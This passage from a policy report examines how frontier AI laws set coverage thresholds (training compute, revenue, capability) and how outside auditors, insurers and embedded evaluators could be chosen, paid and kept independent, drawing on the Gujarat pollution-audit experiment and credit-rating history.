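Somebody has to decide which computing operations count toward the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines, summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), include the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data, even data it later discards. They exclude failed experiments and artificial data that is already public. The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other "material modifications", but they don't mention artificial data. A model near the threshold could therefore exceed it under one reading but not another.

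Waivers can also make a rule depend on trust in a single authority. A developer above the EU's threshold can submit evidence that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject it. The guidelines limit the danger of favouritism by keeping the duties in place during the review and requiring the Commission to give reasons. New York's law itself exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and the work of Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state helps to fund. A university's model can be as dangerous as a company's, although academic research may deserve lighter rules.

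Any fixed number will also need updating. The Commission can change the EU's thresholds by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can veto. It can also decide to place a single model in the systemic-risk class. This helps with a dangerous model below the threshold, but it brings back the case-by-case judgement that a general rule was supposed to avoid. California leaves changes to its legislature, which is slower but prevents any single official from moving the threshold to favour a developer. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, aiming for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

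Enforcement leaves the most room for discretion. In the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and an attorney general can choose not to. A federal technology law has already gone unenforced in a similar way. Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market by 19 January 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended the order several times. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a European system shared between the Commission and the member states, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for the most powerful models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice may receive greater trust and lower fines.

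New York and Illinois have a partial remedy for selective enforcement, perhaps by accident. Both must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, so anyone can check whether one is missing. Registered developers also split the regulator's costs, so each developer that fails to register raises the others' bills and gives them a reason to complain. But the list shows only who has registered, and a developer on it could still be breaking its own safety framework.

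### Counting training operations

Regulators like training operations because a developer can estimate them before training starts, using a standard formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than an average English word. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

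Meta published the figures needed to check this calculation for Llama 3.1. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's reported total. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well below the states'.

The European Commission (2025) also accepts an estimate that multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for the same model. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 15% above the first estimate. The two methods use different information, so a developer trying to cheat would have to falsify two sets of records consistently.

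The developer still supplies most of the numbers. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but they usually have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither figure for their leading models. An inspector could ask the cloud company that rents out the chips how long they ran, but several of the biggest cloud companies invest in AI developers or are developers themselves. The EU also allows an error of 30% either way, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, might have used almost 1.3 × 10^25.

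A threshold based on the number of operations used in training covers a huge but harmless model, such as one that only translates, but misses a small model trained on dangerous material, such as the genetic sequences of viruses.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, not whether its models are dangerous. The company's accountants supply the figure. Outsiders can easily check it for a listed company, which must publish audited accounts, but not for a private one. The state laws also count affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company can't escape the rules by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

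The main gap concerns developers that have plenty of money but no product to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would owe the lighter duties in all three states and face hardly any penalty for ignoring them.

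A spending threshold would close this gap, and New York originally had one. The RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It also covered smaller models trained on those models' outputs, a process called distillation, if they cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The final version, signed in March 2026, has neither threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* adds that the state also cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Having the same rules as California saves developers work, but the change removed New York's only explicit provision on distillation.

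Spending figures also have weaknesses. Chip prices change, a company that owns its data centres can choose how to account for them, and one with cheap electricity may stay under a threshold that its competitors exceed.

### Measured capability

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, so measuring that directly seems natural. A law could apply to any model, whatever its size, that raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen by at least a set amount. It would cover a small virus model but not a harmless translator.

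A capability threshold requires trust in whoever runs the test. Developers know best how to get the most out of their own models, and they benefit from a low score. The result also depends on choices that honest testers make differently. For example, a law that covered models able to complete 24-hour tasks would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under one of METR's two estimates but not the other. Nobody can run the test until the model exists, so the developer can't know in advance whether the law will apply.

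The Trump administration chose this kind of threshold for the voluntary testing it set up in June 2026. Classified benchmarks of cyber ability determine which models count as "covered frontier models" (Mintz, *AI*, 2026). The secrecy may keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from showing that officials were inconsistent if they treat one developer's model as covered and a similar one as exempt.

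### The developer as a whole

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover companies, not individual models. Many dangers come from what a company does before it releases anything, including how it guards its models' weights, how much it lets unreleased models do internally, and what its researchers discover. They suggest that the law apply to a company once a measure such as its total spending on AI research and development passes a threshold.

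A threshold based on a company's total research spending is harder to escape by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Accountants and tax authorities already know how to audit this spending, though companies can relabel it. The threshold could wrongly include a carmaker that spends heavily on self-driving software, so it would probably need a second condition about general-purpose models. It would also miss a small group that stole a powerful model or copied its abilities without spending much. The three state laws already partly take this approach, because their revenue threshold applies to the whole company.

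### Four invented developers

Suppose four developers each build a model that would give a novice the same dangerous amount of help with a pathogen. The leader is a rich American company. The newcomer is an American start-up that trained efficiently and used a lot of synthetic data published by others. The foreign lab belongs to an Asian online retailer and releases its model's weights. The fourth is a US government laboratory that keeps its model for internal research.

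| Developer | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Yearly revenue | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 500 billion | 60 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Full duties | Full duties |
| Newcomer | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | $60 million | Basic duties only | Not covered |
| Foreign lab | 80 billion | 40 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | $30 billion, with its parent | Full duties | Not covered |
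| Government laboratory | 700 billion | 50 trillion | 2.1 × 10^26 | None | Not covered unless it supplies the model in the EU | Exempt in New York and Illinois; unclear in California |

Only the leading developer has to meet every requirement, and the fines are unlikely to deter it. A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of its revenue, whereas the EU could fine it up to $600 million.

The newcomer escapes the rules almost entirely, although its model is just as dangerous. The Commission could still place the model in the systemic-risk class, on its own initiative or at the request of the Act's panel of independent scientists, but someone would have to notice the danger first. If the newcomer raised enough money from investors to train above 10^26 operations, all three states would classify it as a frontier developer, but its low revenue would still protect it from their main fines. The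 EU could then fine it up to €15 million, about a quarter of its revenue.

The foreign lab's rich parent makes no difference in the United States, because the model is below the first threshold in the state laws. In Europe, the lab loses the exemptions for open models once training passes 10^25 operations, and it must appoint a representative in the European Union whom the authorities can hold to account. This has limited effect, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies the model becomes responsible for it only after using more than a third of the original training computation, which here is over 6 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

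The government laboratory used the most computing of the four and has the fewest duties. New York and Illinois define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. California's law has no such definition, but a state has little power to regulate a federal laboratory. The EU's definition of a provider, quoted in *Article 101*, includes public authorities, so the Act could apply if the laboratory supplied its model in Europe for purposes other than defence or national security.

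### Does training compute still track risk?

The newcomer is hypothetical but plausible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further in step-by-step reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models.

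One reason for this is that training is becoming more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.6 × 10^24. The estimate is uncertain, but even a much slower decline would eventually allow models with dangerous abilities to be trained below any fixed computing threshold.

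Distillation can be faster still. DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on the same competition by nine percentage points. The European Commission's guidelines, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises them, count the computing used to generate the artificial examples, but that is usually a tiny fraction of what it took to train the larger model. It is also hard to check when a developer has quietly collected answers from someone else's model.

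Models can also perform better by using more computing after training. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it could use 172 times as much computing to solve them. Its training was the same in both cases, so a threshold based on training compute would not distinguish between them. Developers have shifted their budgets accordingly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less computing to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released about five months earlier.

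The EU amended its AI Act in the summer of 2026 but kept its training-compute threshold at 10^25 operations. Illinois adopted California's threshold of 10^26 that year, while the White House preferred tests of cyber ability. These choices show that legislators who want a number outsiders can check have not found a better one than training compute, though the choices are not evidence about risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a reasonable case in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to find models that deserve closer tests, and not as a measure of danger. The developers with the most computing power still tend to reach a new ability first, and imitators later reach it with less. A rule that covers the leaders can therefore give everyone else some warning. That may be enough for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time to repair their software.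 It is much less reassuring for pathogens, because the second model that can help make one is as dangerous as the first.

A fixed compute threshold will also cover more models over time. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If the law instead covered any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they expected it to capture about 15 new models a year. This threshold would rise automatically as training runs grew, so there would be no official to lobby over where to set it. But developers could not be sure before training whether their models would be covered, and the threshold would depend on the size of the largest run, which the leading company keeps secret.

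### Do thresholds protect the biggest firms?

Stigler's theory suggests another worry, that large developers may welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford. If safety tests, lawyers and reports cost $10 million a year, the leader in the example would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them and the newcomer about 17%. Anthropic publicly supported California's SB 53 before it passed, but a big developer's support for a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule disadvantages smaller rivals.

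A newcomer below the risk threshold pays nothing to comply, because the laws don't cover it. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Europe's 2018 privacy law, by contrast, applies to small firms as well as large ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after it took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. This suggests that a rule with no threshold hurts small firms more than one with a high threshold.

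Thresholds can still discourage growth. In France, many labour rules apply once a firm has 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms with 49. An AI company with $490 million in revenue might similarly delay a sale until January to stay under a $500 million threshold, though it would be unlikely to give up a profitable business to avoid publishing a safety framework. The effect would be stronger if crossing the threshold meant waiting months for a licence. Legislators could weaken the effect by phasing in the duties, as Illinois does by giving a newly large developer 90 days before its audit duty begins.

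Under the present laws, the objection looks weak, because their duties are light and fall on companies that can easily afford them. But exempting small firms makes the laws less protective. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's stricter predecessor in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to large models, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. California's legislators conceded in the new law that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

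The law could reduce that drawback without burdening every start-up by covering any developer that exceeds a threshold for training operations or research spending, or whose model fails a published capability test. A newcomer below the other two thresholds would have no obligations until its model failed the test, and a company would gain little by keeping its training run small. Somebody would still have to test models that no other rule covers, and the small developers with the most dangerous models may be the least likely to volunteer.

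## Who should choose, pay and license the inspectors?

The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points open. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the biggest risks.

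Even an honest and skilled auditor has a conflict of interest if the developer hires it. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and finds that a new model's safeguards fail. If it reports this, it may lose the contract, and other developers will hear that it delays releases. Without any bribery, the auditors who stay in business over several years will tend to be those who give developers the benefit of the doubt.

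### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while properly measuring a typical textile plant's pollution cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

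*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

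Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit and only 19% fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants to which they had been randomly assigned. The improvement therefore came from changed incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

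The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary between plants), mostly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

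The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped by itself. But the changes also support one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody re-checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not assigned at random.

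Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors randomly (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*), but they don't mention conflicts of interest arising from payment (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025).

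### What carries over to AI?

AI assessors have the same reasons to please a client as Gujarat's auditors did, and a regulator could copy the re-checks used there. The first assessor would log every test, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. This would probably expose a manager who dropped 35 awkward requests from a refusal test.

AI systems are harder to measure consistently than pollution. Two competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same waste pipe, but it is "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first may have been dishonest, or the second may be better at getting past safeguards. Paying assessors to agree with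 the re-check could encourage everyone to run the same mediocre test. It would be safer to reward them for finding failures that another team can reproduce.

AI also has far fewer assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of groups can test a frontier model thoroughly, and their staff often know the people they assess. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation after the investigation ended. METR, which carried out the investigation, says it takes no money from frontier developers, so a central payment pool would not remove personal ties like this one.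 An assignment system would need rules about family, former employers and future jobs, but strict rules could leave almost no eligible assessors.

An assessor also needs time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields, such as financial auditing, a regulator might assign an auditor for longer than a year. An AI assessor could, for example, serve a fixed three-year term that the developer couldn't end early.

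Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst plants. But under the White House accord, an auditor's findings go to a committee of the developer's own board.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are a closer comparison in some ways, because a few firms dominate the market and judge events that may be years away. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

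Credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times, which allowed John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie to compare them in a 2012 study. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

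The conflict became notorious in the financial crisis of 2008. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry. Bad models and a collapsing housing market explain a lot of that, so the figure alone does not prove bias. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues offer more specific evidence. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that the agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

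When investors pay for credit ratings, people who didn't pay can still use them once they are public, and investors who already hold a bond may not welcome a downgrade. The first problem would be even worse for AI safety assessments, since everyone benefits from knowing that a model is dangerous but few people would pay to find out. The money probably has to come from developers, taxpayers or insurers. If developers pay, somebody else should set the fee and choose the inspector.

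### Five designs for outside inspection

Most current proposals would have private inspectors do the detailed work and governments license them. This approach has become more attractive in the United States since *Trump v. Slaughter* made it harder to protect a regulator from the president.

**Regulatory markets.** Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposes that a government decide what level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators would write the technical rules, check compliance and compete for customers, while the government monitored their results and could withdraw their licences. Officials would not need to know the best way to test a model, only whether a private regulator was doing its job. They could judge this by counting incidents when the harm is frequent,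 as with fraud. But a catastrophe may not happen for decades, and until it does, a careless regulator can have the same record as a careful one. Developers would notice much sooner which regulator was cheaper and less inconvenient.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer may choose a private body, authorised and overseen by the government, to certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the law protects the developer from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several private bodies should try different methods. He includes safeguards to stop these bodies from competing by lowering their standards, but developers still have a reason to choose whichever body certifies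 most easily. If the certificate turns out to be worthless, the people harmed may also have lost their right to sue the developer.

**Independent verification organizations.** Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, has turned his ideas into model legislation. The government sets safety outcomes, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) work out how to test for them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted label and some legal certainty. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate. A Fathom article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares the process to a crash test rather than an audit of whether a developer kept its promises. Testing for outcomes would fix a weakness in California's SB 53, which enforces a safety framework that the developer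 wrote itself. But car insurers fund the best-known US crash-testing institute, while an IVO would be funded by the companies it tests. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this the key flaw in all such proposals, including the IVO scheme in the federal FRONTIER Act.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with access to confidential information examine a company's models, computer security, internal use of AI and decision-making. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has to take the company's word for. The first is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers. The second requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. The paper recommends that the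 most advanced developers reach it soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The levels could help readers see what they would still have to take on trust after an audit. A pass at the first level may mean a model did well on tests of material the company supplied, while a pass at the fourth would mean the company had not hidden anything important. The auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed.

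Brundage and colleagues would limit conflicts of interest through financial disclosure, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but their plan doesn't depend on it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the design closest to Gujarat's. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors' income would not depend on developers' approval, but because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the assignments might be able to leave.

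| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | State regulator | Regulator, not the factory |
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Developer | Developer | Government | Developer can switch; government can revoke the licence |
| Ball's private governance | Developer, if it opts in | Typically the developer | Government | Developer can switch or leave; government can end the authorisation |
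| Fathom's IVOs | Developer, if it opts in | Typically the developer | Government | Same as Ball's |
| Frontier AI auditing | Mainly the developer, under standard terms | Developer, until there is an alternative | An accreditation programme | Developer within the contract; an oversight board can revoke accreditation |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Pooled industry fees | Clearinghouse | Presumably the clearinghouse |

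The clearinghouse protects best against pressure from developers but is more exposed to pressure from the government. One federal body would control accreditation, money and assignments, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss whoever ran it. An administration could then assign a lenient auditor to a friendly developer and the toughest one to a developer that criticizes it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. That board is less independent than it looks, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and, since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, can remove them at will. In 2025 the SEC's new chairman asked the board's chair to leave, and she did. The president can now dismiss the SEC's commissioners.

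A public lottery would reduce this danger. If the clearinghouse published the list of qualified auditors and the reasons for excluding anyone, outsiders could check that it had drawn a name fairly, and even a biased director would have little influence over the draw. The director could still bias the list, but Congress could make that harder by letting several authorities, such as state governments and a foreign testing institute, add names, and by letting excluded auditors appeal to a court.

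Companies may resist any such scheme. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex debt products. The final law instead told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Companies could reasonably object that an assigned inspector may be incompetent and has less reason to work quickly. The accuracy payments in Gujarat dealt with part of that problem, but AI regulators would need a convincing measure of accuracy before they could use such payments.

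### Connecticut, California and Virginia

States have begun to try the IVO model. Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers. A company could use its certificate to help defend itself in court, but would not be fully immune.

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have gone further by letting developers earn protection from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm done to others) if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has only told a state commission to study IVOs.

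Connecticut's approach is safer for a first attempt. If a certificate is only evidence, a victim's lawyers can show that the inspector did poor work, and the court can then ignore the certificate. Under a full shield, nobody may be able to examine the inspector's work in court. But the weaker benefit may attract fewer developers, and the companies that most need inspection may be the least interested.

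The pilot could also test whether inspectors are more lenient with the clients who chose them. Connecticut could let half the participating companies choose their IVO, assign IVOs to the rest at random, and pay a university to repeat some of each IVO's tests. A few dozen companies would be too few to measure rare failures, but might be enough to show a difference in leniency.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

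AI Frontiers' alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An inspector who wrongly approves a model loses some reputation, but an insurer may have to pay the victims.

Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $1 billion of insurance. The insurer believes it has a 1 in 200 chance each year of paying the full amount, so it expects to lose an average of $5 million a year and charges $8 million. If the real chance is 1 in 20, the average loss is $50 million a year. The insurer has good reason to spend a few million dollars finding out which figure is right, and to demand better safeguards before offering cover. The developer still chooses and pays the insurer, but an insurer that overlooks danger to win business risks its own money.

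This has worked in other industries. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how insurers funded standards for electrical equipment and crash ratings for cars. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance can correct incentives that are already bad. AI developers are racing one another, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them before they had paid for all the harm.

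Insurers want to reduce payouts, though, and that does not always reduce harm. According to Trout, after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. Laws that require companies to disclose incidents, and make them liable without proof of negligence, would reduce the incentive to hide the facts.

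Another weakness is that the insurance pays only up to a limit. In the example, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion. The insurer therefore has a strong motive to make both less likely, but no motive to make the larger one less severe.

Insurers are mostly moving away from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist insurers offer AI cover, but their limits are only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than a third of the smallest property loss that the three state laws count as catastrophic.

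Insurers have understandable reasons to leave. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests for an insurable risk: insurers can't estimate how often losses will occur, the largest possible loss is too great, and customers know much more about their systems than insurers do. A fault in one popular model could also harm thousands of businesses at once, so an insurer couldn't rely on premiums from unaffected customers to pay the claims.

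Trout is more hopeful because insurers have priced rare disasters before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. The insurers were much closer. But reactors of that era changed slowly and resembled one another, whereas a frontier developer may release several models in a year, each with new abilities.

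Nuclear power also shows how an industry can cover losses too large for one insurer. Each US reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The law limits the industry's liability beyond that. CSIS recommends preparing a similar layered scheme for AI, with government support for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. That support would help victims, but it would also shift some of the risk to taxpayers and give insurers less reason to inspect carefully.

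Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the companies it covers. If OpenAI and Google both had to pay when an Anthropic model caused a disaster, they would have a reason to insist on seeing Anthropic's safety tests. The policy could give them this access, which rival developers now lack, through the mutual's inspectors. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly suggests that shared liability would encourage AI firms to monitor one another, and notes that many of the largest US law firms already insure each other this way.

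But if all six members of a mutual wanted to release models faster, they might agree to relax its standards. They might also set conditions that a newcomer couldn't meet. To guard against this, a government could require outside directors and publish the mutual's standards. If developers had no duty to join, the richest could avoid inspection by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks.

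Insurance would probably work best alongside independent inspection. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs because insurers need reliable information about developers' safeguards. An insurer that hired the IVO would lose money if an unsafe model passed inspection, unlike a developer that wanted to release its model. This arrangement would still need public rules for losses above the insurance limit, because the insurer wouldn't pay for them.

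### Inspectors inside the company

An inspector who visits once a year can miss a lot, because developers change their models constantly and use some of them internally long before release. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer and has nearly the same access as an employee. They might read internal messages about a failed test, examine a model during training and question the engineers who built it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier developers.

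Few outsiders have anything like this access now. Most assessments rely on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice calls on developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access for testing. But access to a model is much less than access to the company, because an evaluator who can only send questions to a model cannot learn what its developer decided to leave out of a safety report.

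METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a voluntary arrangement. METR could test the model for about four weeks before release, see the model's written reasoning and ask OpenAI about its training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. A developer may have good reasons to check a report for trade secrets or dangerous details, but a developer with the right to approve the whole text can also remove an embarrassing conclusion.

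A better contract would separate these powers. The developer could ask the evaluator to remove specific passages, and someone outside the company could settle disputes. The evaluator would always be free to publish its overall conclusion, the access it had received and the number of passages withheld. It would also need the right to report urgent dangers directly to a public authority.

Voluntary access can end whenever the developer wants. A company can decline to renew a contract, offer the next model too late for proper testing, or stop answering questions. The public may not notice a missed assessment, because there is no report to show for it. Evaluators know they can lose access, and may soften their criticism so that they are invited back.

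Financial law has a partial remedy. A US listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. It must also ask the former auditor to state in a public letter whether the auditor agrees with the company's description. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to report within days that an evaluator had left or lost access, and let the evaluator publish its own version of events despite any confidentiality agreement. Developers could still dismiss a critical evaluator, but investors, insurers and legislators would find out.

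Longer contracts would help too, though an evaluator who spends three years in a company's offices may come to share its view of acceptable risk. Rotating evaluators regularly reduces that danger but loses some of the knowledge each has built up. It therefore helps to keep some assessors who don't need a developer's goodwill. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* on the forum LessWrong, a member of the research group Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A group without those relationships can criticise a developer more freely but has less inside information.

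## Can rival states check each other's AI development without trusting each other?

Beijing has little reason to trust a US-licensed inspector who works inside OpenAI with the company's permission, even if that inspector reassures Americans. Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese inspector at Alibaba. Yet the two governments might want to hold each other to a limit, such as not releasing a powerful model widely before testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. A country that kept this promise alone might only fall behind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who answered a question about pausing dangerous AI development by asking whether China would pause too.

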